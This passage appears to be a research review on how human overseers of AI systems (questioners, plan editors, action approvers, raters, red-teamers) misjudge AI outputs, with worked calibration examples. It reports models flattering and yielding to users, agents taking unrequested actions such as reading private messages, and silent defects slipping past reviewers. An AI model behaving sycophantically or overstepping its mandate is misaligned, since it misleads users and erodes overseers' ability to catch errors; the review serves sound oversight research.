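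Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. Compared with people who saw no such arguments, they moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong, but they were not reliably more accurate overall and had worse Brier scores. Recchia and colleagues explain that the other group scored better because it mostly deferred to the model with high confidence, and the model was usually right. A reviewer can therefore be well calibrated on average because she trusts a good system, yet be no help when it fails.

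### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues had participants do research instead of having a conversation. They paid 106 freelancers to each check GPT-4's answers to 48 questions. The freelancers read an answer and its reasoning, then searched online for about 20 minutes. Half also got a list of questions to research, which the model had written to help people verify its answer.

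The list didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without it. Ten others who searched without seeing an AI answer were also right 73% of the time, and two of them did better than all 106 people in the main study. Experts had judged only about 40% of the model's suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

After their research, people were surer of GPT-4's answer whether it was right or wrong, even when they could earn a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer. The paper shows the size of the rise for wrong answers only in charts, but it reports that, without the list, the odds people gave to the model's answer grew by a factor about twice as large when the answer was right. The research therefore helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, even though it raised their confidence in both.

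Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer of a conclusion whenever they confirmed any of the claims behind it. A doctor who looks up a drug and confirms that it treats the patient's condition may feel surer of the draft, even though she has not checked the dose. This could happen without her feeling any control over the model. The freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's errors although they had no say in what it wrote.

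### Long conversations and hard questions

An earlier experiment seemed more encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a model answered questions better than people alone or the model alone. They thought people's questioning strategies, such as asking for specific facts and cross-examining the model, had contributed.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that longer conversations went with worse answers on factual questions. People sent an average of 4.52 messages when their final answer was right and 5.60 when it was wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.61 and 5.80. On reading-comprehension questions, length made no difference.

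This does not mean that talking to the model made people less accurate. People probably talked longer about questions they found difficult, which they were also more likely to get wrong. Suppose half of the questions are easy, and people send three messages about each and get 90% right. On the hard half, they send six messages about each and get 60% right. Conversations then average 4.2 messages when the answer is right and 5.4 when it is wrong, even if no message affects any answer. These invented figures are close to the real ones.

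Recchia and colleagues propose that the original success may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy would beat either people or the model alone without anyone having to spot an error in the model's reasoning. But it would stop working once the model could correctly answer every question its users could.

### The missing group that only reads

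Apart from Khan and colleagues' comparison, these experiments cannot show what asking questions does to confidence. Somebody who questions a model also receives its advice, and the advice alone could change both her answer and how sure she is. If A is the effect of reading the advice and Q is the additional effect of being able to ask about it, then

change after the conversation = A + Q

A study that measures people before and after a conversation with an AI can't separate the effect of questioning the AI from the effect of reading its arguments. Comparing debate with consultancy doesn't separate them either if judges can ask questions in both. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the Brier score worsened by 0.069 after consultancy, but people who only read the consultant's arguments might have done just as badly, because half of the consultants were arguing for a falsehood.

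Researchers could fill much of this gap by pairing each questioner with someone who only reads the same exchange. This would take little extra work, since they could give transcripts of the existing conversations to new judges. The readers should come from the same pool of people as the questioners, and ideally researchers would randomly assign people to the two roles from the start.

Such a comparison would leave out one real benefit of asking, which is that a questioner can find out what she doesn't know, while her reader gets answers to someone else's questions. Researchers would therefore also need a group that reads arguments nobody has steered. Khan and colleagues' static debates come close to this. Judges in their interactive debates both asked questions and got answers to them, and the combination made no detectable difference to accuracy.

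### How much a reply should change a reviewer's mind

It is reasonable to become more confident after a good answer. How much more depends on how likely the same answer would have been if the model were wrong:

new odds of being right = old odds × (chance of this reply if right / chance of this reply if wrong)

Suppose the doctor thinks a draft is 80% likely to be sound, or odds of 4 to 1. She asks why the model chose the dose and gets a fluent explanation. If the model would explain a wrong dose just as fluently, the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should still be 80% sure. Any additional confidence comes from getting an answer, not from its content.

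In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) build a theory on a similar distinction. They borrow from computer science the idea of a weak checker who tests the claims of a much more powerful source. Asking the model for clarification may help a person decide what to check next, but only a check with a known chance of exposing an error counts as evidence, whatever the model says. Their example is an organiser who tests a conference timetable by comparing randomly chosen entries with fixed records.

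The doctor could similarly check the draft against the patient's chart. Suppose the draft makes ten statements she can check, and an unsound draft has exactly one of them wrong. If she checks three at random, she has a 30% chance of finding the error. If all three are correct, the ratio is 1/0.7 and her confidence should rise from 80% to about 85%. That three careful checks justify so small an increase suggests that a pleasant conversation could easily raise her confidence too much.

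Zhang and colleagues prove that requiring a claim to pass enough checks can keep the chance of accepting a false one below any chosen limit, even if the model answers strategically. But the proof requires a known limit on how often the person makes mistakes, and each added check gives a true claim another chance to fail. The theory describes what good questioning would achieve, but they tested the approach only with models as checkers and didn't measure how well people do it.

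### An AI that agrees with its overseer

Asking questions can also make a model's replies less informative, because many questions reveal what the person thinks. Language models tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them even when criticism would be more useful. If the doctor asks, "This dose is fine for her kidneys, isn't it?", the model may agree because of her phrasing. A reviewer who only reads the draft cannot influence it in this way.

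Recent models still give in when users challenge their answers. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), simulated users repeatedly challenged GPT-5.4-mini on factual questions and argued for other answers, usually wrong ones. Under this pressure, the model's accuracy was 59.6% without special instructions, 81.9% when it was told to put accuracy first, and 8.7% when it was told to agree with users and validate them. An overseer who challenges a sound answer may therefore talk the model out of it and then take the changed answer as proof that she was right.

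Naveed and Fain also had 200 people each discuss three policy questions with one version of the model, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. People who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than people who talked to the ordinary one. They also found it less respectful, satisfying and trustworthy. The ordinary version and the deliberately sycophantic ones got similar ratings, perhaps because the ordinary one was already agreeable. In a separate study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ reliably between versions.

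Policy opinions have no right answers, so this experiment cannot show whether people's confidence became better or worse calibrated. Two earlier experiments that Naveed and Fain describe have the same limitation. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic AI made people in personal conflicts more confident that they were in the right, and Rathje and colleagues found that it made people more certain of their political views.

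*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports an experiment on beliefs that could be right or wrong. Novices worked on problems with a chatbot that was either high or low in sycophancy, and rated their confidence in a set of statements before and after. The less sycophantic chatbot turned more of their wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones. The sycophantic one therefore left people with more of their original misconceptions, which is the kind of harm that matters in oversight.

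*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) uses a task in which people try to discover a hidden rule. It predicts that feedback confirming people's guesses will raise their confidence more than feedback that could prove them wrong, even among those who never find the rule. If so, sycophancy can mislead people who are neither vain nor careless, just because they treat the chatbot's agreement as independent evidence.

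The odds formula shows how large the resulting error could be. Suppose the doctor is 80% sure of her verdict and tells it to the model. An independent colleague would agree with her 90% of the time if she were right and 30% if she were wrong, so the colleague's agreement should make her about 92% sure. A sycophantic model might agree 90% of the time if she were right and 60% if she were wrong, so its agreement should make her only about 86% sure. If she gives both the same weight, she will be about six percentage points too confident after the model agrees, whether or not she feels in control.

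Debate offers some protection against sycophancy, because one of the two models has to argue against whatever the judge believes. This may partly explain why people's confidence was better calibrated after debates than after consultancies, though the consultants in those experiments had to defend an assigned answer and could not simply agree with the judge. Researchers could test the effect of agreement directly by letting everyone question a model but hiding each person's opinion from it in half of the conversations. If confidence rose more when the model knew the person's opinion, but accuracy did not, sycophancy would be a better explanation than perceived control.

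## Editing the plans and approving the actions of AI agents

Someone who questions a chatbot can judge its answer before anyone acts on it. An AI agent, usually built around a language model, carries out a task itself in several steps, using tools such as a file system, an email account or a booking service. Suppose the hospital gives the doctor an agent that reads a patient's chart, renews a prescription, books a blood test and then writes to the patient. If the doctor misses a wrong dose, the pharmacy may dispense it before anyone reads the agent's message.

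Many agents write a plan first, then carry it out one step at a time. They turn each step into an action with specific values, such as the drug, dose and pharmacy, and use the result in the next step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several points where a user can step in. The user may approve the whole plan once, or approve each action before it runs. Some agents ask for approval only when an action would reach outside a sandbox, a closed-off area where mistakes do little harm. Some tools also let the user edit an action before approving it, or send a plan back with comments.

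### Changing the plan or the actions

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested what happens when people can change an agent's plan, its actions, both or neither. The 248 participants did six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and planning a trip to Japan, with an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now several generations old. Participants allowed to edit the plan could rewrite, add, delete or split its steps. Those allowed to step in during execution saw each proposed action and could approve it, give feedback so that the assistant tried again, or choose the action and fill in the values themselves.

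The group that could neither edit plans nor step in during execution saw the plans and results but couldn't influence them. Most experiments on questioning an AI lack a read-only group like this. Most people who had a say used it. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and of the 124 who could step in during execution, 114 changed at least one action.

Having a say did not significantly change how much people trusted the assistant. For each plan, He and colleagues also asked whether people trusted that carrying it out would give a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. Trust was calibrated only about half the time in all four groups.

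The reason is that people trusted nearly all the plans. The reported scores imply that people who couldn't edit the plans trusted 87% of the flawed ones and 87% of the perfect ones. If distrusting a plan counts as flagging an error, their d′ was about zero and their criterion c about 1.1. All the plans were neatly numbered and covered most of the request, so the flawed ones looked much like the perfect ones.

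The scoring rule is a little unfair, though. When the assistant worked alone, the flawed plan for paying a credit card bill led to the right result 78% of the time and the perfect plan for the trip to Japan only 6% of the time, so someone who foresaw both outcomes would have scored badly.

People who could edit plans were less confident about the planning than those who could do nothing, and people who could step in during execution were less confident about the execution. Both differences were statistically reliable, and they are the opposite of what we would expect if having a say inflated overseers' confidence. Accuracy stayed about the same. Success across the six tasks ranged from 47% to 56%, with no reliable difference between the groups.

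He and colleagues did not test why confidence was lower. People who took part in both stages found the work more demanding, and this may have made them less sure. Deciding whether a step is right could also remind people that it might be wrong, which they can easily forget when only watching. Participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale, so the results can't show whether the lower confidence matched their accuracy better.

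### Why editing spoiled one plan and repaired another

The averages conceal opposite effects in different tasks. The table shows how often each group ended up with a correct result.

| Task | No say | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm (perfect plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Trip to Japan (perfect plan, wrong action) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
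| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the alarm task, the assistant had to set a 7:30 alarm for every weekday, cancel Thursday's and set one for Thursday evening instead. Its plan scored a perfect 5.0 out of 5 for quality. After editing, the average score fell to 4.3 among people who could change only the plan and to 4.8 among those who could also step in later. Any edit that affects the quality of a perfect plan makes it worse, and adjusting an accurate forecast usually makes it less accurate too.

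The format made this kind of damage easy because the assistant turned each main step into exactly one action. Deleting a main step or merging two therefore also removed an action. Across all the tasks, people pressed the delete button 394 times, the add button 183 times and the split button 126 times. Some later asked for an undo button. He and colleagues do not report which edits spoiled the alarm plan, but careless deletions are a likely cause.

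The two groups that edited the plan had the same editing tools, so the tools don't explain the gap between 4.3 and 4.8. The gap may be due to chance, but people who also supervised execution may have learned to edit better by seeing how the steps they had written turned out in each task.

In the currency task, the same one-action rule caused the original error. The user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, but the plan put both transactions in a single main step, so the assistant bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Users could fix this by splitting the step in two, and editing raised the plan's average quality from 2.0 to 2.3 and 2.4. People who could step in only during execution could influence the outcome in other tasks, but here they had no way to add the missing step, and none of them succeeded. Even among those who could edit the plan, nearly nine in ten failed, although a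 tutorial had explained the rule.

The plan for the trip to Japan was perfect, but when the assistant had to choose from several itineraries, it usually picked one that did not match the request. Editing the plan could not prevent this mistake because it happened only when the assistant acted. When people saw the chosen itinerary on a card and could reject it, success rose from 6% to 23%, but most still approved it. To notice the mistake, they had to compare the itinerary with a long request that named seven attractions, one of them on a fixed date.

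Having a say therefore helped when people could both see an error and correct it at that moment. People approving a plan cannot yet see or correct the errors that come later, and these were common. Of 717 tasks with a perfect plan, 235 still ended in a wrong result, and in about half of those the assistant had entered a wrong value in an action. For example, a doctor who approves the step "renew the prescription at the current dose" has not checked the dose that the agent will enter.

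### A chance to refine the plan

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, found a pattern closer to the claim, though in a much smaller study. Thirty people judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. One planner, a conventional search program, was always right. The others used the language model GPT-4o and were right half the time. With one of these, people could request a refinement by choosing one of two lines in the plan, and the model rewrote the plan from that line onwards.

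At the end, people rated their trust in the planner they could refine at 4.45 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.85 for the basic version, but they judged fewer of its plans correctly (1.38 out of 2, compared with 1.52). Neither difference was statistically significant, and the gap in accuracy amounts to about four judgements out of roughly 60 for each planner. The results would fit the idea that having a say raises trust and lowers accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed a revised plan must be better and checked it less carefully.

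The main problem, which a larger sample would not have solved, is that people judged the two planners at different points and with different information. With the basic planner, they accepted or rejected the plan, learned whether it was right, and then rated their trust. With the refinable planner, they saw the revised plan before accepting or rejecting it, and they were not told whether the refinement was right. Since half of the basic planner's plans were wrong, people had just read about its mistakes when they gave it the lower rating. They may have trusted the refinable planner more only because nobody had pointed out its errors.

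The accuracy scores have the same weakness, because people judged an original plan in one case and a rewritten plan in the other. Scores can also depend heavily on whether people see the answer before they judge. Another version of the planner told people whether the plan was right, and why, before they decided whether to accept it. They judged 1.76 out of 2 plans correctly on average, which Chen and colleagues credit to the explanations. But these people had already seen the answer, and they still got about 12% of the plans wrong.

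A fair comparison would show two groups the same rewritten plans and ask them the same questions at the same point. Only one of the groups would have chosen where the rewriting began.

### Satisfaction with refining and with checking

People may prefer refining an output to checking it. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 chatbot users, most of them students and daily users, about their habits and satisfaction.

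| What people reported | Correlation with satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Often asking the chatbot to improve its answer | 0.48 |
| Preferring to approve automatic actions | 0.39 |
| Feeling comfortable telling the chatbot it is wrong | 0.38 |
| Double-checking information before acting on it | 0.21 |

The last correlation fell to 0.10 and was no longer reliable when Pyae used people's rank order instead of their exact scores. Double-checking was also unrelated to trust, with a correlation of 0.01. If refining makes people more satisfied than checking does, a company that designs for satisfaction will give users more ways to reshape outputs and little help finding errors.

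But this survey can't show that refining causes satisfaction. Satisfaction could instead lead to refining, because people who enjoy a chatbot have more reason to keep working with it. A third factor, such as a general liking for chatbots, could also produce both answers. If that liking correlated at 0.7 with each answer, the two answers would correlate at about 0.49 even if neither affected the other. Some people also tend to tick high numbers whatever the question, which makes all the answers in a questionnaire look related.

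Pyae measured each habit with a single question, and two of the questions were about preference or comfort rather than behaviour. Respondents could prefer to approve actions without reading them first, or feel comfortable correcting a chatbot without noticing when it is wrong. Pyae did not measure how many errors they caught. Most were satisfied, with an average rating of 4.22 out of 5, but they rated their control over the chatbot at only 3.33.

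### Approval prompts and fatigue

The simplest way to give overseers a say is a permission prompt, which lets them approve or reject an agent's next action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked for approval by default before running commands or modifying files. Over time, this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

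Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts asking them to allow an action. They reject 39% of the agent's plans. The contrast suggests that people engage more with plans, but it does not prove that they approve actions carelessly. Most commands are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. And people may reject a plan because they want something else, even if they found no mistake in it.

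Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify making automated checks the default, so it had an interest in manual review doing badly. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they would have had something to lose if a file was destroyed. Both are reasons to doubt that the exact figure applies to ordinary users, but weaker reasons to doubt that people miss most dangerous commands, since 86% is well above half.

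The decline over a session is harder to interpret because Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for the testers. If they wrongly blocked 3% of safe commands early on, their d′ was about 0.9. If they still blocked 3% after 50 prompts, d′ had fallen to about 0.2, and they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. But if that rate had dropped to 0.5%, d′ had not changed, and they had just become more reluctant to block anything. Some of the decline may also reflect differences between testers, because those who approve quickly may get through more prompts.

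Many users avoid permission prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without making clear how it would affect the files. A few involved both problems.

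A long record of approvals is poor evidence that people have come to trust an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving.

### Writing the rules in advance

One way to deal with too many permission prompts is to let people decide in advance what an agent may do, which gives them a larger say than clicking through requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a test of this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

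One group approved or denied every action. A second decided only on the actions that a model referred to them. A third first wrote rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, with the options "allow", "ask" and "never". The people who wrote rules stopped about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed every action and 54% in the group helped by a model. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the group that wrote rules and the group that reviewed every action remained statistically significant.

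The rules themselves let little through. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. They then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40.3% and 46.1% in the other groups. These rates are not quite comparable, because people who had chosen "never" for private data no longer saw those requests, which left more permissive people to answer them. That cannot explain the overall result, because the 40% includes everything the rules blocked automatically.

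People may have approved more after writing rules because they assumed the rules had already dealt with the risky cases. But the three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show that writing rules caused the increase. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, though the gap was slightly larger among those recruited before then.

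People in all three groups felt highly in control, and neither their sense of control nor their ratings of their uncertainty differed reliably between groups. Those with the largest say stopped the fewest unrequested actions, yet felt no less in control. These results are mixed for the argument about overseers, because the larger say did not improve accuracy but also did not produce the increase in perceived control that the argument starts from.

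Yan's results also show that people don't always approve prompts automatically. Participants who were asked to approve each action stopped 60% of the unrequested ones but only 6% of those the task required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. However, they saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third were for something nobody had requested. A programmer reviewing her hundredth command of the day has a much harder job. Some approvals of unrequested actions may also not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome.

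### When the prompt hides the problem

Someone can read an approval prompt carefully and still be unable to tell that the action is wrong. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The request seems fine because the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

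In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Everyone had the same say, but the information on the screen varied.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.210 |
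| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.187 |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.164 |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.143 |

The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance, but the improvement from the first to the last is large. With everyone's answers pooled, d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, and c fell from about 0.75 to 0.2. With more information, people became better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones (d′) and readier to refuse (c). Some bad approvals therefore come from prompts that give too little information, and telling people to concentrate would not prevent them.

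Hossain and colleagues describe the falling Brier score as better calibration, but most of the fall comes from higher accuracy. Accuracy was 68% with the first version of the prompt and 81% with the last. Someone who always gave those rates as her confidence would get Brier scores of about 0.217 and 0.155, and the scores in the table are only slightly better. Better information clearly made people's decisions more accurate, but it is less clear that it made them better at knowing which of their decisions were right.

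### Not looking and being falsely confident

A person who approves a dangerous command may not have read it, or may have read it and wrongly decided that it was safe. Only the second case involves a false belief about the command, and someone who didn't read it may know that she hasn't checked it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one user interviewed about accepting AI output without evaluating it said, "I know I am doing it. I know it is not good".

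People who approve commands without reading them are not necessarily overconfident. Suppose five of 1,000 commands are dangerous, and a programmer approves all 1,000 without reading them. If she says she is 99% sure that each one is safe, she is slightly underconfident, because she is right 99.5% of the time, even though she catches none of the dangerous ones. Researchers therefore have to look at the dangerous commands separately, and record whether she opened the details and how long she spent on them. Anthropic did not report asking its testers how sure they were, so its experiment shows that people miss dangerous commands, but not that they are falsely confident about them.

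Dissanayake and colleagues found better evidence of false confidence in an experiment with 36 people who did programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a defect that the available checks did not reveal. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Many of those who missed a defect had looked for problems, but they had run general checks that could not expose it or had misread signs of it.

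Making errors easier to find does not necessarily reduce false confidence. Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a new display helped people find errors in the record of an agent's actions faster but also raised their false confidence. Neither experiment compared people who had a say with people who did not, so the false confidence may come from poor checking rather than from feeling in control.

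The two failures have different causes, so they need different remedies. A doctor who clicks "approve" 80 times a day without reading needs fewer prompts or more time. Neither would help a doctor who reads every prompt and feels reassured because the drug and the patient's name are right and the pharmacy is open. She has to learn that those checks don't show whether the dose is right.

### Whether overseeing makes people worse at it

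Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem grows with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more material than anyone can follow, so users fall back on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. This example comes from research on how developers oversee agents. One such study, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), had 17 participants, 12 of them from one company, so these habits may be less common elsewhere.

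People who stop doing a task themselves gradually lose the skill they need to check it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because a more capable system leaves its operator less prepared to take over when it fails.

When training a model, developers often treat people's approval as a sign that it has done well. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will reward that kind of output, which makes the next user's checking even more superficial. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval that no longer means someone has checked the work.

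Mitchell and colleagues respond to three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They answer that these help only people who still have the attention and skill to use them. The third is that well-aligned agents will not need overseers. They respond that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on human preferences cannot correct for bad oversight if the preferences come from the same worn-out overseers.

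The early steps of this argument have more support than the later ones. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, but this decline happened within one session and might disappear after a night's sleep, unlike a lasting loss of skill. Much of the evidence for lasting damage comes from other kinds of AI use, such as essay writing. The feedback loop through training is a plausible prediction that Mitchell and colleagues do not test. The second objection is also stronger than the reply suggests, because in Hossain and colleagues' study, better information cut unsafe approvals by more than half without any change in the reviewers' skills.

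If Mitchell and colleagues are right, overseers could become overconfident because their accuracy falls while their confidence stays the same. In her first month, a doctor might be 90% sure of her approvals and right 90% of the time. Two years later, she might still be 90% sure but right only 80% of the time. A half-hour experiment would not detect this change.

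## Reviewers' choices in rating and red-teaming

A person who approves an agent's action decides what happens next. Other reviewers judge AI outputs so that developers can train, test or repair a model. Raters, also called annotators, label outputs or choose the better of two. Red-teamers try to make a system fail so developers can fix the faults. A hospital might ask its doctors to do both before it adopts a drafting tool, first marking sample replies as safe or unsafe and then trying to get the tool to recommend a wrong dose.

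Raters and red-teamers often have a say in how they work. Raters may edit labels that a model suggests, discuss their disagreements or help write the guidelines. Red-teamers may choose which faults to look for and how, and many judge whether their own attempts succeeded. Red-teamers are harder to score than raters, because they have to find the faults themselves and nobody has a list of the ones they missed. Raters see every item they have to judge, so anyone with an answer key can score them.

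### Editing the labels a model suggests

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how seeing a model's suggested labels affects raters. They hired 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations, most of them about vaccine decisions in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic. The labels were themes such as "mistrust or skepticism", and five people labelled each excerpt. Some raters saw no suggestions, some saw GPT-4's labels in a list, with or without a note that they came from AI, and some saw those labels already highlighted on the form. All raters could choose whichever labels they thought fitted.

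People took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although those with suggestions also had to answer a question about how good the suggestions were. At the end, everyone rated their confidence in their answers on a five-point scale, and all three kinds of suggestion reliably raised these ratings. The paper is inconsistent about whether this also happened in a partial repeat with conversations from Boston.

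The suggestions changed which labels people applied. Without suggestions, at least three of the five people applied only 40% of the labels GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, they applied 81% to 87%. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from four excerpts to 19, so an analyst counting themes would have reached a different conclusion about why people got vaccinated.

It is unclear whether the new labels were worse. There was no answer key, people working without suggestions often disagreed with each other, and GPT-4 may have noticed themes they overlooked. Suggestions did not reliably change how many people failed the comprehension checks, but those checks used labels that nearly everyone in a pilot had agreed on, so they would not have revealed a subtler loss of accuracy.

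Everyone had the final word on their labels, so having a say does not explain the extra confidence. If anything, the people without suggestions, who produced every label themselves, had more say, yet they were less confident. A more likely cause is seeing a model agree with one's reading of a text. To isolate the effect of editing, researchers would need another group that saw the same suggestions but could only mark them right or wrong.

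Edited labels can also make developers overconfident. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels people had chosen without help and 0.79 against labels they had chosen after seeing its suggestions. Llama 3.1, an open model, similarly went from 0.44 to 0.79, though neither model had improved. A hospital could likewise overrate a drafting tool if it tested the tool against replies that doctors had made by editing the tool's drafts.

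### Agreement and accuracy

When there is no answer key, developers often judge raters by how far they agree. A common measure is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between raters, not their accuracy. It is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

If five doctors each judge 80% of replies correctly and make their mistakes independently, any two of them agree on 68% of replies, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. If half of the replies are safe, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.36, which looks poor. The majority verdict is still right 94% of the time, because three or more of them rarely misjudge the same reply. If all five instead accept a suggested verdict from a model that is also right 80% of the time, kappa rises to 1, but the majority verdict is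 right only 80% of the time.

Similarly, in the vaccine conversations, all five people applied 8% of GPT-4's labels when they had not seen those labels, and 38% when the form highlighted them.

Discussion also makes raters agree more. For *FactPICO* (2024), evaluators checked plain-language summaries of medical research and disagreed on many questions, even after the researchers had clarified the instructions. The researchers then had them discuss the documents on which they had disagreed most. Agreement rose, and was also high on 15 documents they judged independently afterwards. The evaluators had therefore learned a shared standard and not just given way to each other, but we can't tell from the agreement figures whether it was the right standard.

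In tasks with right answers, the results for people are mixed. *Cicero* (2018) describes a system in which crowdworkers argue about difficult questions in real time. Many said they understood the task much better afterwards. When workers later answered questions alone, those who had joined a discussion were right 73.9% of the time in one task, compared with 66.7% for those who had not. In a second task, based on a word game, the figures were 52.0% and 46.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the test used only four questions in the first task and one in the second, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

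*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) provides clearer evidence of a benefit. A second estimate made without discussion reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%, while discussion reduced it by significantly more. Participants were estimating numbers, though, whereas a rater often has to choose between "safe" and "unsafe".

Discussion also helps when the raters are AI models. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025), it raised accuracy and agreement on all five datasets, though agreement ended up nearly perfect, so disagreement could no longer show which answers were doubtful. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), models' individual ratings of papers were closer to human experts' verdicts after a group discussion than before it. These results don't show how discussion affects people's confidence. When Heath and Gonzalez had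 people discuss sports results, the participants became more confident but no more accurate.

Raters have more influence still when they write the guidelines. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), crowdworkers discussed their disagreements in groups of two or three and could leave only once someone had proposed a guideline for future annotators. The researchers added five of these guidelines to the instructions for judging whether comments were toxic. A guideline raises agreement among later annotators whether it is good or bad. A good one can correct a mistake for all of them, but a bad one makes them all repeat the same mistake, as with "treat a dose as safe if the patient has had it before".

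Disagreement can also carry information that a majority vote discards. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) had people judge whether a model had broken rules on hate speech in conversations about particular demographic groups. Members of the group being discussed said it had in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other people. The researchers describe the members as more sensitive, but there was no answer key, so the gap could also mean that members needed less evidence before flagging something. The annotators' written reasons suggest that at least part of the gap came from what people noticed, since members more often objected when a conversation referred to their group indirectly. When two annotators disagreed strongly, a third read both sets of reasons and gave a separate verdict, and the researchers kept all three verdicts.

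### Judging one's own attacks

Many red-teamers decide for themselves whether they have succeeded. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in which 324 crowdworkers made nearly 39,000 attempts to get AI assistants to produce harmful answers. The workers picked their own topics, and the researchers deliberately let them decide what "harmful" meant. After each conversation, the workers rated their success from 0 to 4. On average, they reported succeeding about 35% of the time.

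Three other people then reviewed each of 1,000 of these conversations. Attackers differed from reviewers somewhat more than reviewers differed from each other. When the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, kappa was 0.49 among all four raters and 0.55 among the three reviewers. Three of the six possible pairs of raters include the attacker, so if chance agreement was about the same in every pair, kappa between an attacker and a reviewer was about 0.43.

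These figures measure how often attackers and reviewers agreed, not whether attackers overrated themselves. If an attacker and a reviewer agree about 80 conversations out of 100, the attacker may have claimed 20 successes that the reviewer rejected, or claimed ten such successes and missed ten that the reviewer saw. Someone who has spent time on an attack might well overvalue the result, as people do with other things they have made, but this comparison cannot confirm it. Some attackers also asked for information about weapons or drugs, and the researchers doubted that they had the expertise to tell whether the answers were dangerous.

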